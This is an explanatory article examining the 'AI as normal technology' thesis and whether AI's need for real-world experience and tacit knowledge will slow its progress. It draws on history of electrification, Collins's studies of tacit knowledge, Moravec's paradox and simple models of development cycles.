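# AI as Normal Technology: Will a Lack of Hands-On Experience Slow AI Progress?

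## The "normal technology" thesis and where experience enters it

"AI as normal technology" is a view about how and how fast artificial intelligence will change the economy and society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to matter on the scale of electricity or the internet, but they expect its large effects to take decades. They also think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

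"AI as Normal Technology" expects change to take decades, partly because much of what a useful system needs to know comes only from using systems in real settings, where errors can do serious harm and results come back slowly. If so, progress on many valuable tasks is limited by how fast systems can learn from acting in the world. This claim is the experience bottleneck. Critics reply that text, simulation or a more efficient learner could supply the same knowledge much sooner. The claim is often made alongside a separate one, that even AI that is already capable spreads slowly through firms, hospitals and courts, but either could be true without the other.

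By calling AI "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, whose own development determines what happens to everyone else. Many readers have misunderstood the word. It does not mean minor or dull, since electricity is also normal in their sense. They call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

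These roles are hard to separate in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably "will not (and should not)" let AI developers quickly scale up experiments involving people and organisations, which is both a forecast and advice. If governments take the advice, that will help make the forecast come true, and a slow spread of AI would then be weak evidence that it couldn't have spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the forecast as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

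### Four stages from laboratory to economy

The thesis depends on dividing technological change into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through the economy, along with the changes in organisations, laws and habits this requires. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own "speed limit", their term for anything outside the laboratory that caps how fast AI can develop or spread.

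Narayanan uses software as the running example in his slides for a World Bank conference, which have the same title as the essay. He calls the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation" in the slides, but the table keeps the essay's names.

| Stage | Example from software | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
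| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Products can do more than they do dependably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

Narayanan updated the example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Models were improving rapidly, and coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, had let programmers use the models' latent abilities. Early users mostly tried "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and accepts more or less what comes back. Programmers then found that this worked poorly for production software and developed more careful methods.

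The fourth stage, he says, has hardly begun, even in software. It might replace single programs used by billions of people with software made for one team, and perhaps end separate software companies, though he calls all of this speculation. He also estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and being accountable for the result.

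The limit on products doesn't show up in a single accuracy figure. Suppose an agent scores 70 percent on a test. It may solve the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a firm can hand it those tasks and keep the others. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it close to useless to a firm that wants to automate the work. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, on the team's measures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan calls this difference the capability-reliability gap.

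The main evidence for the fourth stage is historical. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, although some engineers already foresaw what electricity would do to factories and shops. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the change in manufacturing to between 1880 and 1930. Factories had used water wheels and steam engines to drive long shafts and belts, and in those years they switched to electric motors on individual machines. In Narayanan's account, which emphasizes the delay, factory owners first replaced the steam boiler with an electric generator and left everything else in place, which did not work. The gains came once they saw that power could go wherever they needed it, and rearranged the building, the workforce and the hiring around that. He says this took 40 years.

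Factory electrification is a good precedent for slow diffusion, but it gives much weaker support to the experience bottleneck. In this account, the delay came from buildings and working practices, not from any need for electric motors to learn from experience.

### How developers make a language model

To see where experience could enter, one needs a rough idea of how current systems come to know anything.

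The first stage is pretraining. Developers assemble a very large body of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and train a network of adjustable numbers, its weights, to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens, training pushes down the average

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident wrong guess raises L a great deal and a confident right one hardly moves it. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can continue almost any kind of document, and in the process it picks up facts, styles and a fair amount of reasoning. The model takes no actions at this stage. It meets only the records that other people left of theirs.

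Reinforcement learning comes next, usually after some training on worked examples. The model now produces whole attempts, such as a proof, a program or a series of steps on a computer. A human rater, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This is a kind of practice, with consequences, but it happens mostly in settings the developer has built, and it is easiest where a machine can check the answer. Narayanan says in his keynote that AI is still much better at such verifiable tasks than at others.

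The developer then deploys the model, and its weights normally stay fixed from then on. A deployed model can draw on the current conversation, and some products save notes between sessions, but a mistake made in one hospital does not by itself improve the model in another. For that, the developer has to collect records of use and train the model again. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting improvement from experience after release. Narayanan criticizes the field for mostly trying to stop models from forgetting old skills, whereas a person who sleeps on a problem may return with a better way of representing it. He offers this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

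The dispute about experience is largely about how far the first two stages can substitute for what happens in the third.

### What the later stages teach the earlier ones

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the four stages form a loop, so slow diffusion can delay AI's development as well as its effects. If the stages ran strictly in order, it would delay only the effects. Steve Newman, who writes about AI timelines, summarises the loop in *Lab vs. Life*, a post that Narayanan and Kapoor both reviewed in draft. He writes that later steps depend on earlier ones, and that the earlier ones can advance only with feedback from the later ones.

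Suppose a company sells a coding agent to an insurer. In its first month, the agent breaks a payroll program that depends on an odd file format, which three employees know about and nobody has documented. The company learns that the format exists, that its agent does not ask about such things, and that its tests missed the problem. It can use these lessons in the next version, but it could not have learned them before the sale, and it won't learn the next one until it has another customer. Each round takes longer when a failure could kill someone, which is why driverless cars are the essay's main example.

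The company could not have read about the file format beforehand because much knowledge, as Narayanan and Kapoor write in a passage that Newman quotes, is "tacit in organizations and is not written down", let alone available in a form from which a system could learn passively. Newman describes this as the "how we do things here" of each workplace. He adds that trade secrets and privacy rules keep even some written knowledge out of training data. Nobody yet has certain other knowledge, such as whether a new drug works or what an economic policy will do, and finding out may take experiments on people. Somebody could write down the payroll format tomorrow, or let an AI system watch the three employees at work, but existing records cannot reveal the result of a trial that no one has run.

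Narayanan makes the point most bluntly in his World Bank slides: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." The heading above those words is "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". In the essay, "innovation" means products and "invention" means the methods underneath them, so on a narrow reading the claim is that a firm cannot make a good legal or medical product without putting early versions in front of lawyers or doctors. Newman reads the essay more broadly, as implying that each step in AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous version.

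"AI as Normal Technology" gives some support to each reading. It says that its case for slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", which fits the narrow reading, and it separately attributes the limits on methods research to researchers crowding around fashionable ideas. Yet the remark about the internet seems to be about models in general. The narrow reading is easier to defend, since few people doubt that products improve with use. But it also leaves critics more room to reply that a laboratory could build a much better general model without waiting for customers, and that this model might then need only a little experience in each new workplace. Newman mentions a version of this reply, in which a system that became extremely good at writing code would also pick up general skills and need less feedback elsewhere.

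### The opposing picture

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), came out two weeks before the essay, and readers have contrasted the two ever since. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In the scenario, capability grows fast inside a few laboratories. The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on a Lawfare podcast as a system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo expected this milestone in early 2027 if trends held. In the scenario, such systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and large effects on the world follow within years.

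The same group replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect a loop of self-improving AI to begin within 2 to 10 years. Slow adoption by hospitals matters little to that forecast, which depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. The companies face little regulation and already use their own models. On this view, AI still improves through use, but that use can happen within a single AI company.

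The two camps also disagree about current AI adoption. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and takes this as a sign that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Some of the gap must come from differences in what each survey counted as use. Neither figure measures whether the models got better at medicine through use, which is what the experience bottleneck would predict.

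### How the authors have restated the thesis

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as a claim about causes. They argue that there are many steps between a gain in capability and its effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so most of the opportunities to shape the outcome come at that stage. Many limits on what AI can do are external to it, and better technical design cannot remove them. They insist that their prediction of slow change does not depend on models ceasing to improve. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, persuaded people of their view, and said that a breakthrough the next day should not change anyone's mind back.

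This makes the thesis harder to refute but also harder to test, since rapid progress on benchmarks no longer counts against it. The *Guide* acknowledges that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. But it also concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

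By the July 2026 keynote, this exception had moved from the footnotes to the opening argument. Narayanan now defends the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He does not expect that to change everything at once. He sees self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which automatically brings the others. A system that designed its own successor would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. But the exception matters, because if a development inside a laboratory could break the framework, some of the important limits are inside the laboratory too.

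Experience also has a different role in the keynote. Narayanan lists tacit knowledge among the barriers to economic transformation, along with reliability, regulation and the work of connecting models to existing systems. Professions such as medicine and law hold this knowledge, and someone has to make it available to the models. He also says that the economic potential of AI already exists and that capability is not holding it back. The World Bank slide presented hands-on experience as the way AI would improve, while the keynote treats practical knowledge as something an already capable system lacks in a particular workplace and has to be given during adoption. This version of the thesis could still hold even if AI needed little real-world experience to become capable, provided that hospitals, courts and firms still took decades to reorganise around it.

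## What practice teaches that a description leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the idea of tacit knowledge, which philosophers and sociologists had developed decades earlier for other purposes. In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. He was arguing against the view that people act intelligently by consulting a rule in their heads and then applying it. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required a further rule, that rule would require another, and nobody would ever act. At some point a person must be able to act without consulting a rule, and learning more facts won't supply that ability. This is a good argument that some know-how must come before any use of statements. It doesn't show how much must come first, or that only practice can provide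 it, since a newborn calf can stand within an hour or two with little practice.

Such knowledge is usually called tacit knowledge, a term that comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore traces the term to a 1966 essay in which Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. Polanyi's examples included riding a bicycle and recognizing a face. Piore adds the knowledge of organizations and professions, and says that nobody has settled whether people could put all tacit knowledge into words if they tried.

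In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that anyone who uses the term "tacit knowledge" must divide it into three kinds, defined in the summary of his book on Chicago Reference. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we cannot describe how, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and a cyclist needs it to get through traffic.

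### Four gaps in the record

Collins's list is still too short for the dispute about AI, because it covers only knowledge that somebody has and leaves out the results of trials that no one has run. A system that learns from records may lack any of four kinds of knowledge: what nobody wrote down, what nobody can put into words, what nobody yet knows, or local knowledge that keeps changing. People on both sides tend to confuse these gaps, although each needs a different solution.

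Suppose the nurses on a hospital ward know that one infusion pump gives false alarms when its battery runs low, and that the pharmacy responds much faster to phone calls than to orders placed through the official system. No manual mentions either fact, though any of the nurses could explain both in a minute. Either nobody saw a reason to write them down, or somebody chose not to, perhaps because the phone calls may break a hospital rule. As with the insurer's payroll format, most of this missing knowledge could be recorded by asking or watching the people who have it.

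Even a complete description of a job would soon be incomplete, because people keep inventing new ways to do the work. Piore planned his doctoral thesis on the assumption that new factory machines arrived with a blueprint for installing and running them. He found a more haphazard process. Engineers or the vendor's staff got a machine going with help from the plant's maintenance workers, then gradually handed it over to people with less formal training. These people came to understand the machine in their own way, often altered it, and had great trouble explaining what they were doing. Piore connects this with the "Horndal effect", named after a Swedish ironworks where productivity rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years without new capital investment.

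With a bicycle, the difficulty is that a correct description exists and is no help. Polanyi gave one in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a lean of angle θ at speed *v* the bicycle has to follow a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the curve must be four times as wide. Practised riders keep roughly to this rule without knowing it, while a beginner who has memorized it falls off anyway, because nobody can estimate an angle and work out a radius in the time available. But that is a limit of human nerves. A small computer with a tilt sensor and a steering motor can apply the formula many times a second. Traffic is harder to describe. A cyclist has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way, and drivers in another town may show it differently. No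 known formula covers this.

Interviews can't reveal how well an untested drug works, because nobody knows yet. Chemical theory and results from similar compounds can shorten the list of candidates, and a better reasoner could presumably shorten it further. But finding out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years requires giving it to patients and waiting five years. An AI system need not run the trial itself, because it can read the result once doctors publish it. The wait limits what anyone can know by a given date, but it gives no special advantage to those who learn by doing rather than reading.

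The state of a supply chain this week is almost the opposite case, since plenty of people know it and much of it is already written down. A buyer needs to know, for example, that one supplier's kiln is out of action until Thursday and that two containers are waiting for customs. These facts are easy to state but out of date within days. No model can have learned them in pretraining, but a live connection to the firm's order system can supply them without any learning. A change in how things work is harder to detect. If a supplier starts quoting optimistic delivery dates after a change of owner, the database won't show that the dates are optimistic until enough deliveries have arrived late.

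### Copying a laser from papers

Most real cases mix these gaps, including the one in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study of scientists trying to learn a technique from descriptions. The technique was building a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser early in 1970, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because success was easy to recognize.

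None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

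Collins's details suggest that written accounts left things out for several reasons, not only because skill is hard to put into words. Some omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that its articles always contained enough to prove that the work had been done, but never enough for anyone to repeat it. In other cases the builders did not know what mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. For another model, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible, but another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

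Nobody could have written down that the transformer mattered, or that precise electrodes did not, before somebody had built a few lasers, though afterwards each point could be stated in a sentence. The study is therefore strong evidence that somebody has to do the work first, but weaker evidence that every later learner has to repeat it. By the time Collins wrote, two Canadian firms were manufacturing the laser, and a British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Collins also warned that his case was "probably untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis. The field was new, so scientists had not absorbed its unspoken knowledge during their training.

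Scientists can take many years to reproduce a technique developed elsewhere. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibrating crystal comes to rest. Western scientists first repeated the measurement in 1999, about 20 years after the original, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

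### Passing as a physicist

Collins's later work is more encouraging for those who expect machines to learn from language. For about a decade from the mid-1990s, he spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he could hold his own when discussing physics with them over lunch. He called this ability "interactional expertise".

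Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, claim that a person can come to understand a practice completely through immersion in its practitioners' talk, without taking part. They use "understand" to mean what a person can show in conversation. They support this claim partly with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as severely disabled from birth yet completely fluent in spoken language. But nobody learns to do the practice this way. Someone who spent enough time among cyclists could learn to say everything that can be said about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle.

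To find out whether he had such expertise, Collins took a test modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist from the field each answered them. Nine other specialists then read the pairs of answers without names and tried to identify which were from Collins. Seven could not tell, and the other two mistook Collins for the physicist. The test had only nine judges, and it favoured Collins because the rules excluded mathematical and personal questions and the organisers edited out stylistic clues.

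In 2015 he repeated the exercise with comparison groups, which makes the result more informative. Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work each answered eight questions. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the shuffled answers from one to four, so the highest possible total was 32. The specialists averaged 27 and the social scientists 17. The astronomers and astrophysicists averaged only 19, while Collins, who had no physics degree but had talked with specialists over many lunches, got 25.

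Similar games with other groups are consistent with this. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, presumably because blind people have listened to the sighted all their lives. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) likewise found that people well socialized in a group's language could not be told apart, by what they said, from people with full practical experience.

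Critics think Collins and Evans underrate practice. According to Rodrigo Ribeiro, people who are more deeply immersed in practical work tend to understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people will also have heard more talk about the work, so the finding does not separate the effect of practice from the effect of talk. In *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), they argue that much of the evidence Ribeiro and his co-author Lima bring against interactional expertise actually supports it. But they admit that their boldest claim, that talk alone can enable someone to do as well as a practitioner on any test of language, is hard to prove or disprove. A fair test needs people who have had every opportunity to talk with practitioners but no opportunity to do the work themselves.

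Even if the claim is right, somebody has to keep practising. Collins and Evans suspect that anyone who lost touch with the people who do the work would gradually lose the language of the practice. Collins himself was an example of this in the 2015 test, when he marked down the physicists' answers about why one would build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. That had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found the effect to be small and now worried about tiny ripples in the ground instead. By then Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and he had missed the change.

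Collins had also learned over lunch whom to ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had set off a long controversy, published a paper linking those detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had so little credibility left that physicists did not bother, but an outsider could not have learned this from the paper itself. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that language models lack the face-to-face socialization that teaches experts what not to read. A system trained on the whole literature might still learn something from the fact that physicists never discuss a paper.

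Interactional expertise therefore supports a limited version of the experience bottleneck. A community of surgeons has to keep operating for there to be anything worth learning, but an individual learner might understand surgery without ever operating. Collins learned through conversation, where he could ask follow-up questions and be corrected on the spot, so his success doesn't show how much he could have learned from reading alone.

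### Learning what nobody can state

Economists used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. In 2014 David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform without being able to state the rules. A conventional program is a list of explicit instructions, so a programmer can automate payroll, where the rules for calculating a salary can be written down, but not the job of calming an angry customer. Piore, also at MIT, reads Autor as saying that machines will never fully replace the human capacity to generate tacit knowledge, a conclusion he considers premature but not necessarily wrong.

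The main reply, which Autor himself discussed, is that in machine learning nobody has to state the rule. Developers teach a network to recognize cats by training it on many labeled photographs. Nobody has spelled out the regularities that end up in the weights, and often nobody can do so afterwards. Recognizing a face was one of Polanyi's examples of what we know but cannot tell, and phones now use face recognition to unlock. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) reports that algorithms for identifying objects in photographs matched human performance in the 2010s.

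This is a plain counterexample to the claim in Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* that someone must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can use it. The commentary does offer some evidence that unrecorded know-how matters, drawn from 102 randomized trials of programmes to help people into work. Results varied widely, and design, setting and other recorded features explained only about 30 percent of the variation. The commentary attributes part of the rest to the experience of the people who ran the programmes. That may be right, but the unexplained variation also includes measurement error and the effects of anything else the researchers didn't record.

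A system needs examples to learn from, and these are much easier to get for some of the four gaps than for others. Photographs of faces are plentiful, and a bicycle with sensors on it can produce as many records of balancing as needed. A system can learn the ward's workarounds once the hospital lets it read the staff's messages or watch them at work, so the obstacle there is largely permission. For the untested drug, there are no examples of the outcome, only examples of other drugs. In the supply chain, a system can learn from last year's orders how suppliers generally behave, which may be useful, but not which kiln is out of action this week.

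### Moravec's paradox

Even if machines can learn skills that nobody can state, physical skills might be the last they learn. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined animals' senses and movements for something like a billion years. Abstract thought, he argued, was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seemed hard only because people had not yet mastered it. The observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

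Narayanan stresses hands-on experience, but in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) he calls the paradox neither true nor useful. His main objection is to how people choose the tasks they compare. Many tasks, such as measuring how bright an image is, are easy for both humans and computers, and programmers handle them routinely. Many others, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and few serious researchers spend long on them. That leaves the tasks that only one side finds easy, and among those, whatever is hard for people is bound to look easy for machines.

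Narayanan gives examples but no count, so he shows how the pattern could be an illusion without measuring whether it is one. His objection about sampling also doesn't refute Erdil's weaker claim that a task's difficulty for humans is at best loosely related to its difficulty for AI. Their main disagreement is about forecasting. Erdil uses the paradox to speculate about how hard various kinds of work will be to automate, while Narayanan denies that it can predict this.

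The history of computer vision, once a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox, supports Narayanan's view. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, dramatically improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but deep learning also needed graphics chips, which nobody used for AI until much later. He therefore thinks it is "false comfort" to assume that robots can improve only slowly, and he accepts that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

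He is equally sceptical that reasoning comes easily to machines. Computers became very good at chess because the rules are complete and a program can immediately tell whether it has won. In law, he suggests, a system cannot write millions of arguments and get an immediate and accurate verdict on each. In medicine, the limits of the world's existing knowledge may prevent a system from quickly becoming superhuman. He offers both as possibilities and says he could be wrong about reasoning too. But neither obstacle depends on having a body, and both would hold back a human expert as much as a machine. A system that reliably predicted the effects of new drugs from the existing literature would therefore weaken his argument much more than a robot that learned to fold laundry next week.

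## The bottleneck argument, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor have never set out the experience bottleneck as a formal argument. They describe their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they leave most counterarguments for later work. Anyone who wants to test the argument therefore has to supply some of its steps. It seems to need six:

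1. Many valuable tasks require knowledge that is missing from the records available for training.
2. Simulation cannot supply that knowledge.
3. AI systems must therefore get it by acting in real settings.
4. Such experience builds up slowly, because errors are costly, outcomes arrive late and organisations restrict access.
5. No foreseeable learner will need so little experience that this slowness stops mattering.
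6. Automated AI research does not remove the need for experience.

If all six hold, AI cannot become good at these tasks any faster than the world lets it practise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor state the claim about missing records outright, in the passage on tacit knowledge that Newman quotes. They are more cautious about simulation. Their essay says that a class of important applications "cannot easily be simulated", which leaves open that someone could simulate them with enough effort. They had made a similar point in a 2024 newsletter post about self-play, in which a program plays against itself, calculating at length to find good moves, then trains a network on those games and uses the improved network to play better ones. They thought this might also work for writing code, but they expected domains where it works to be "the exception rather than the rule".

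The claim that AI must act in real settings does not follow from the two premises before it, because records and simulations are not the only alternatives to acting. A system could learn about the insurer's odd file format by watching the three employees who know about it, without touching the payroll program. The insurer would still have to let the system in. The argument would be easier to defend if the claim were that AI needs *access* to real settings, whether to act, watch or ask. Much of the delay would remain if access is what takes the time.

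Narayanan and Kapoor give the most support for the claim that experience builds up slowly. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. In the case of cars, a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. The loop took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars. They argue that the cars took longer because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before.

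The claim about future learners is mostly implicit. "AI as Normal Technology" comes closest to stating it when it says there may be no single breakthrough algorithm for learning from few examples in every context. It adds that language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples in a conversation, but only a limited range of them. The argument needs a stronger claim than this, because several partial improvements could cover enough valuable work to make the bottleneck unimportant, even if no single algorithm covered everything. The AI Futures Project focuses its criticism on this point. It says the talk of decade-long feedback loops just assumes that AI will never learn from less data than it needs now, or at least never from less than people need.

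Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about automated research on the point in their *Guide* that better technical design cannot remove external limits. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence for the same reason. But a better design could change how much experience the system needs. If a laboratory automated its research and found a much more efficient learner, it would weaken the bottleneck without changing hospitals or their rules. The claim about automated research therefore depends on the claim about future learners, which they defend least.

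### How strong a claim Narayanan makes

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, nobody can learn the missing knowledge from descriptions, no matter how much they read or how clever they are. In the weak version, people can learn it without real experience, but only slowly or incompletely.

The strong version is more striking but less informative about timing. Even if no written account can teach anyone to ride a bicycle, learning needn't take long, and many children manage it in an afternoon. Getting from "only practice will do" to "this will take decades" still requires the claims that experience is slow to gather and that learners use it inefficiently. The weak version needs those claims too, but it doesn't have to rule out every other way of learning. If reading and simulation could in principle teach a system to run a hospital ward, but would leave it making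 serious mistakes for 20 years, developers would still have to wait for it to gain experience on a real ward.

Narayanan holds the weak version. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the same month as the essay, he and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discuss why an AI agent that books travel might have to fail in front of real customers before it becomes dependable. Cotra summarised his view as saying that AI systems must meet failures in real conditions and learn from them, which is slow, so for now developers write special code for unusual cases instead. Narayanan called this mostly correct, but didn't think programmers would always need to write such code. He said a system can learn to handle unusual cases, though that learning "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". He later told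 her that "much of" the learning has to happen through deployment. When she suggested that better error-checking might make agents dependable without a long period of such learning, he replied that he thought a long period most likely but "not logically required".

He also agreed that it would count against his thesis if training on games carried over well to open-ended tasks, or if somebody built truly convincing simulations. Someone who held the strong version of the thesis would have to call such results impossible. The line about learning by doing in his World Bank slides sounds stronger, but slides leave little room for qualifiers such as "often".

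Narayanan holds only the weak version of the claim, that learning often needs real organisations, so he can accept that AI will master some tasks with almost no real-world practice. He told Cotra that the consequences of errors matter separately from the difficulty of collecting data. He used this to explain why OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was more useful to him than a shopping agent. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a shopping agent's mistake can spend the user's money. One impressive counterexample wouldn't refute the weak version, but defending it requires some estimate of how often learning needs real organisations and how much slower the alternatives are.

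### Development time as a number of cycles

A simple model makes these quantities explicit. Suppose a system improves in cycles, in each of which its developers deploy it, wait for the outcomes and retrain it on what they learn. If each cycle has to finish before the next begins, then

T = N × C,

where *T* is the development time, *N* is the number of cycles and *C* is the length of each one. The numbers below are only illustrative. The board game comes out close to the three hours of training that Newman reports for AlphaZero's chess in *Lab vs. Life*, and the drug cycle is at the short end of the 10 to 15 years that Narayanan gives for clinical trials.

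| Task | What happens in one cycle | Number of cycles | Length of a cycle | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | The program plays itself, then adjusts its weights | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | About 3 hours |
| Software | The model writes programs, tests grade them, the developer retrains it | 1,000 | 1 hour | About 6 weeks |
| Drug | Doctors treat patients and wait, the developer retrains on the results | 3 | 10 years | 30 years |

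The drug takes by far the longest, even though it needs by far the fewest cycles. At the drug's pace of one cycle every ten years, a system learning chess would need a million years to complete its cycles.

Several objections to the bottleneck concern how many cycles of practice a system needs. It would need fewer if text already contains most of the missing knowledge, if skills transfer from other tasks, or if the system learns more from each example. In a hypothetical example Cotra gave Narayanan, a system that had made ten million attempts at video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million.

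Simulation mainly shortens each cycle, by replacing a slow round in the world with a fast one on a computer. The objection that some users are eager also concerns cycle length, because a company that adopts each new model immediately shortens the deployment stage. Automated AI research could reduce both the number of cycles and their length. It could find a learner that needs fewer cycles, and it could speed up retraining, though the benefit of faster retraining depends on the task. Suppose that in the software example the tests take 10 minutes and retraining takes 50. With instant retraining, development would take one week instead of six. If retraining takes a month in each drug cycle, making it instant would save three months out of 30 years.

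The model leaves out something that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize, which is that early rounds have to be small. Suppose a system needs *E* hours of real use in total, its first round may contain only *e* hours, and each later round may be *g* times as large as the one before. After *N* rounds it has had

e × (gᴺ − 1) / (g − 1)

hours. If it needs a million hours and starts with 1,000, it takes 4 rounds when each may be ten times the size of the last, 10 rounds when each may be double, and 30 when each may be only a fifth larger. So a cautious regulator can matter as much as an inefficient learner.

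If each round is twice as long as the last, a system that needed only a tenth as much experience would cut the number of rounds only from 10 to 7, because most of the hours come in the last few rounds. Cutting the experience needed to a thousandth, as Cotra imagined, would leave a single round. Modest gains in data efficiency might therefore do little to ease the bottleneck, while very large ones might nearly remove it, at least for tasks where a single round is short.

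### Experiments on people and institutions

For a drug, one round still takes ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that although AI systems can learn from what people already know, much of the most valuable knowledge is scientific or social-scientific, and extending it will probably require interacting with people and organisations, or even experimenting on them. Their examples range from drug testing to economic policy. They conclude that the social costs of experiments put "hard limits" on how fast anyone can acquire such knowledge.

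A drug trial exposes patients to a treatment that may harm them or may do nothing while their disease gets worse. Narayanan notes in his 2026 keynote that trials often need thousands of people. With economic policy, the people affected usually cannot opt out, and a government that raises the retirement age as an experiment cannot give people back the extra years they worked. Even if an AI system proposed a thousand promising policies in an afternoon, trying them all would be no more acceptable.

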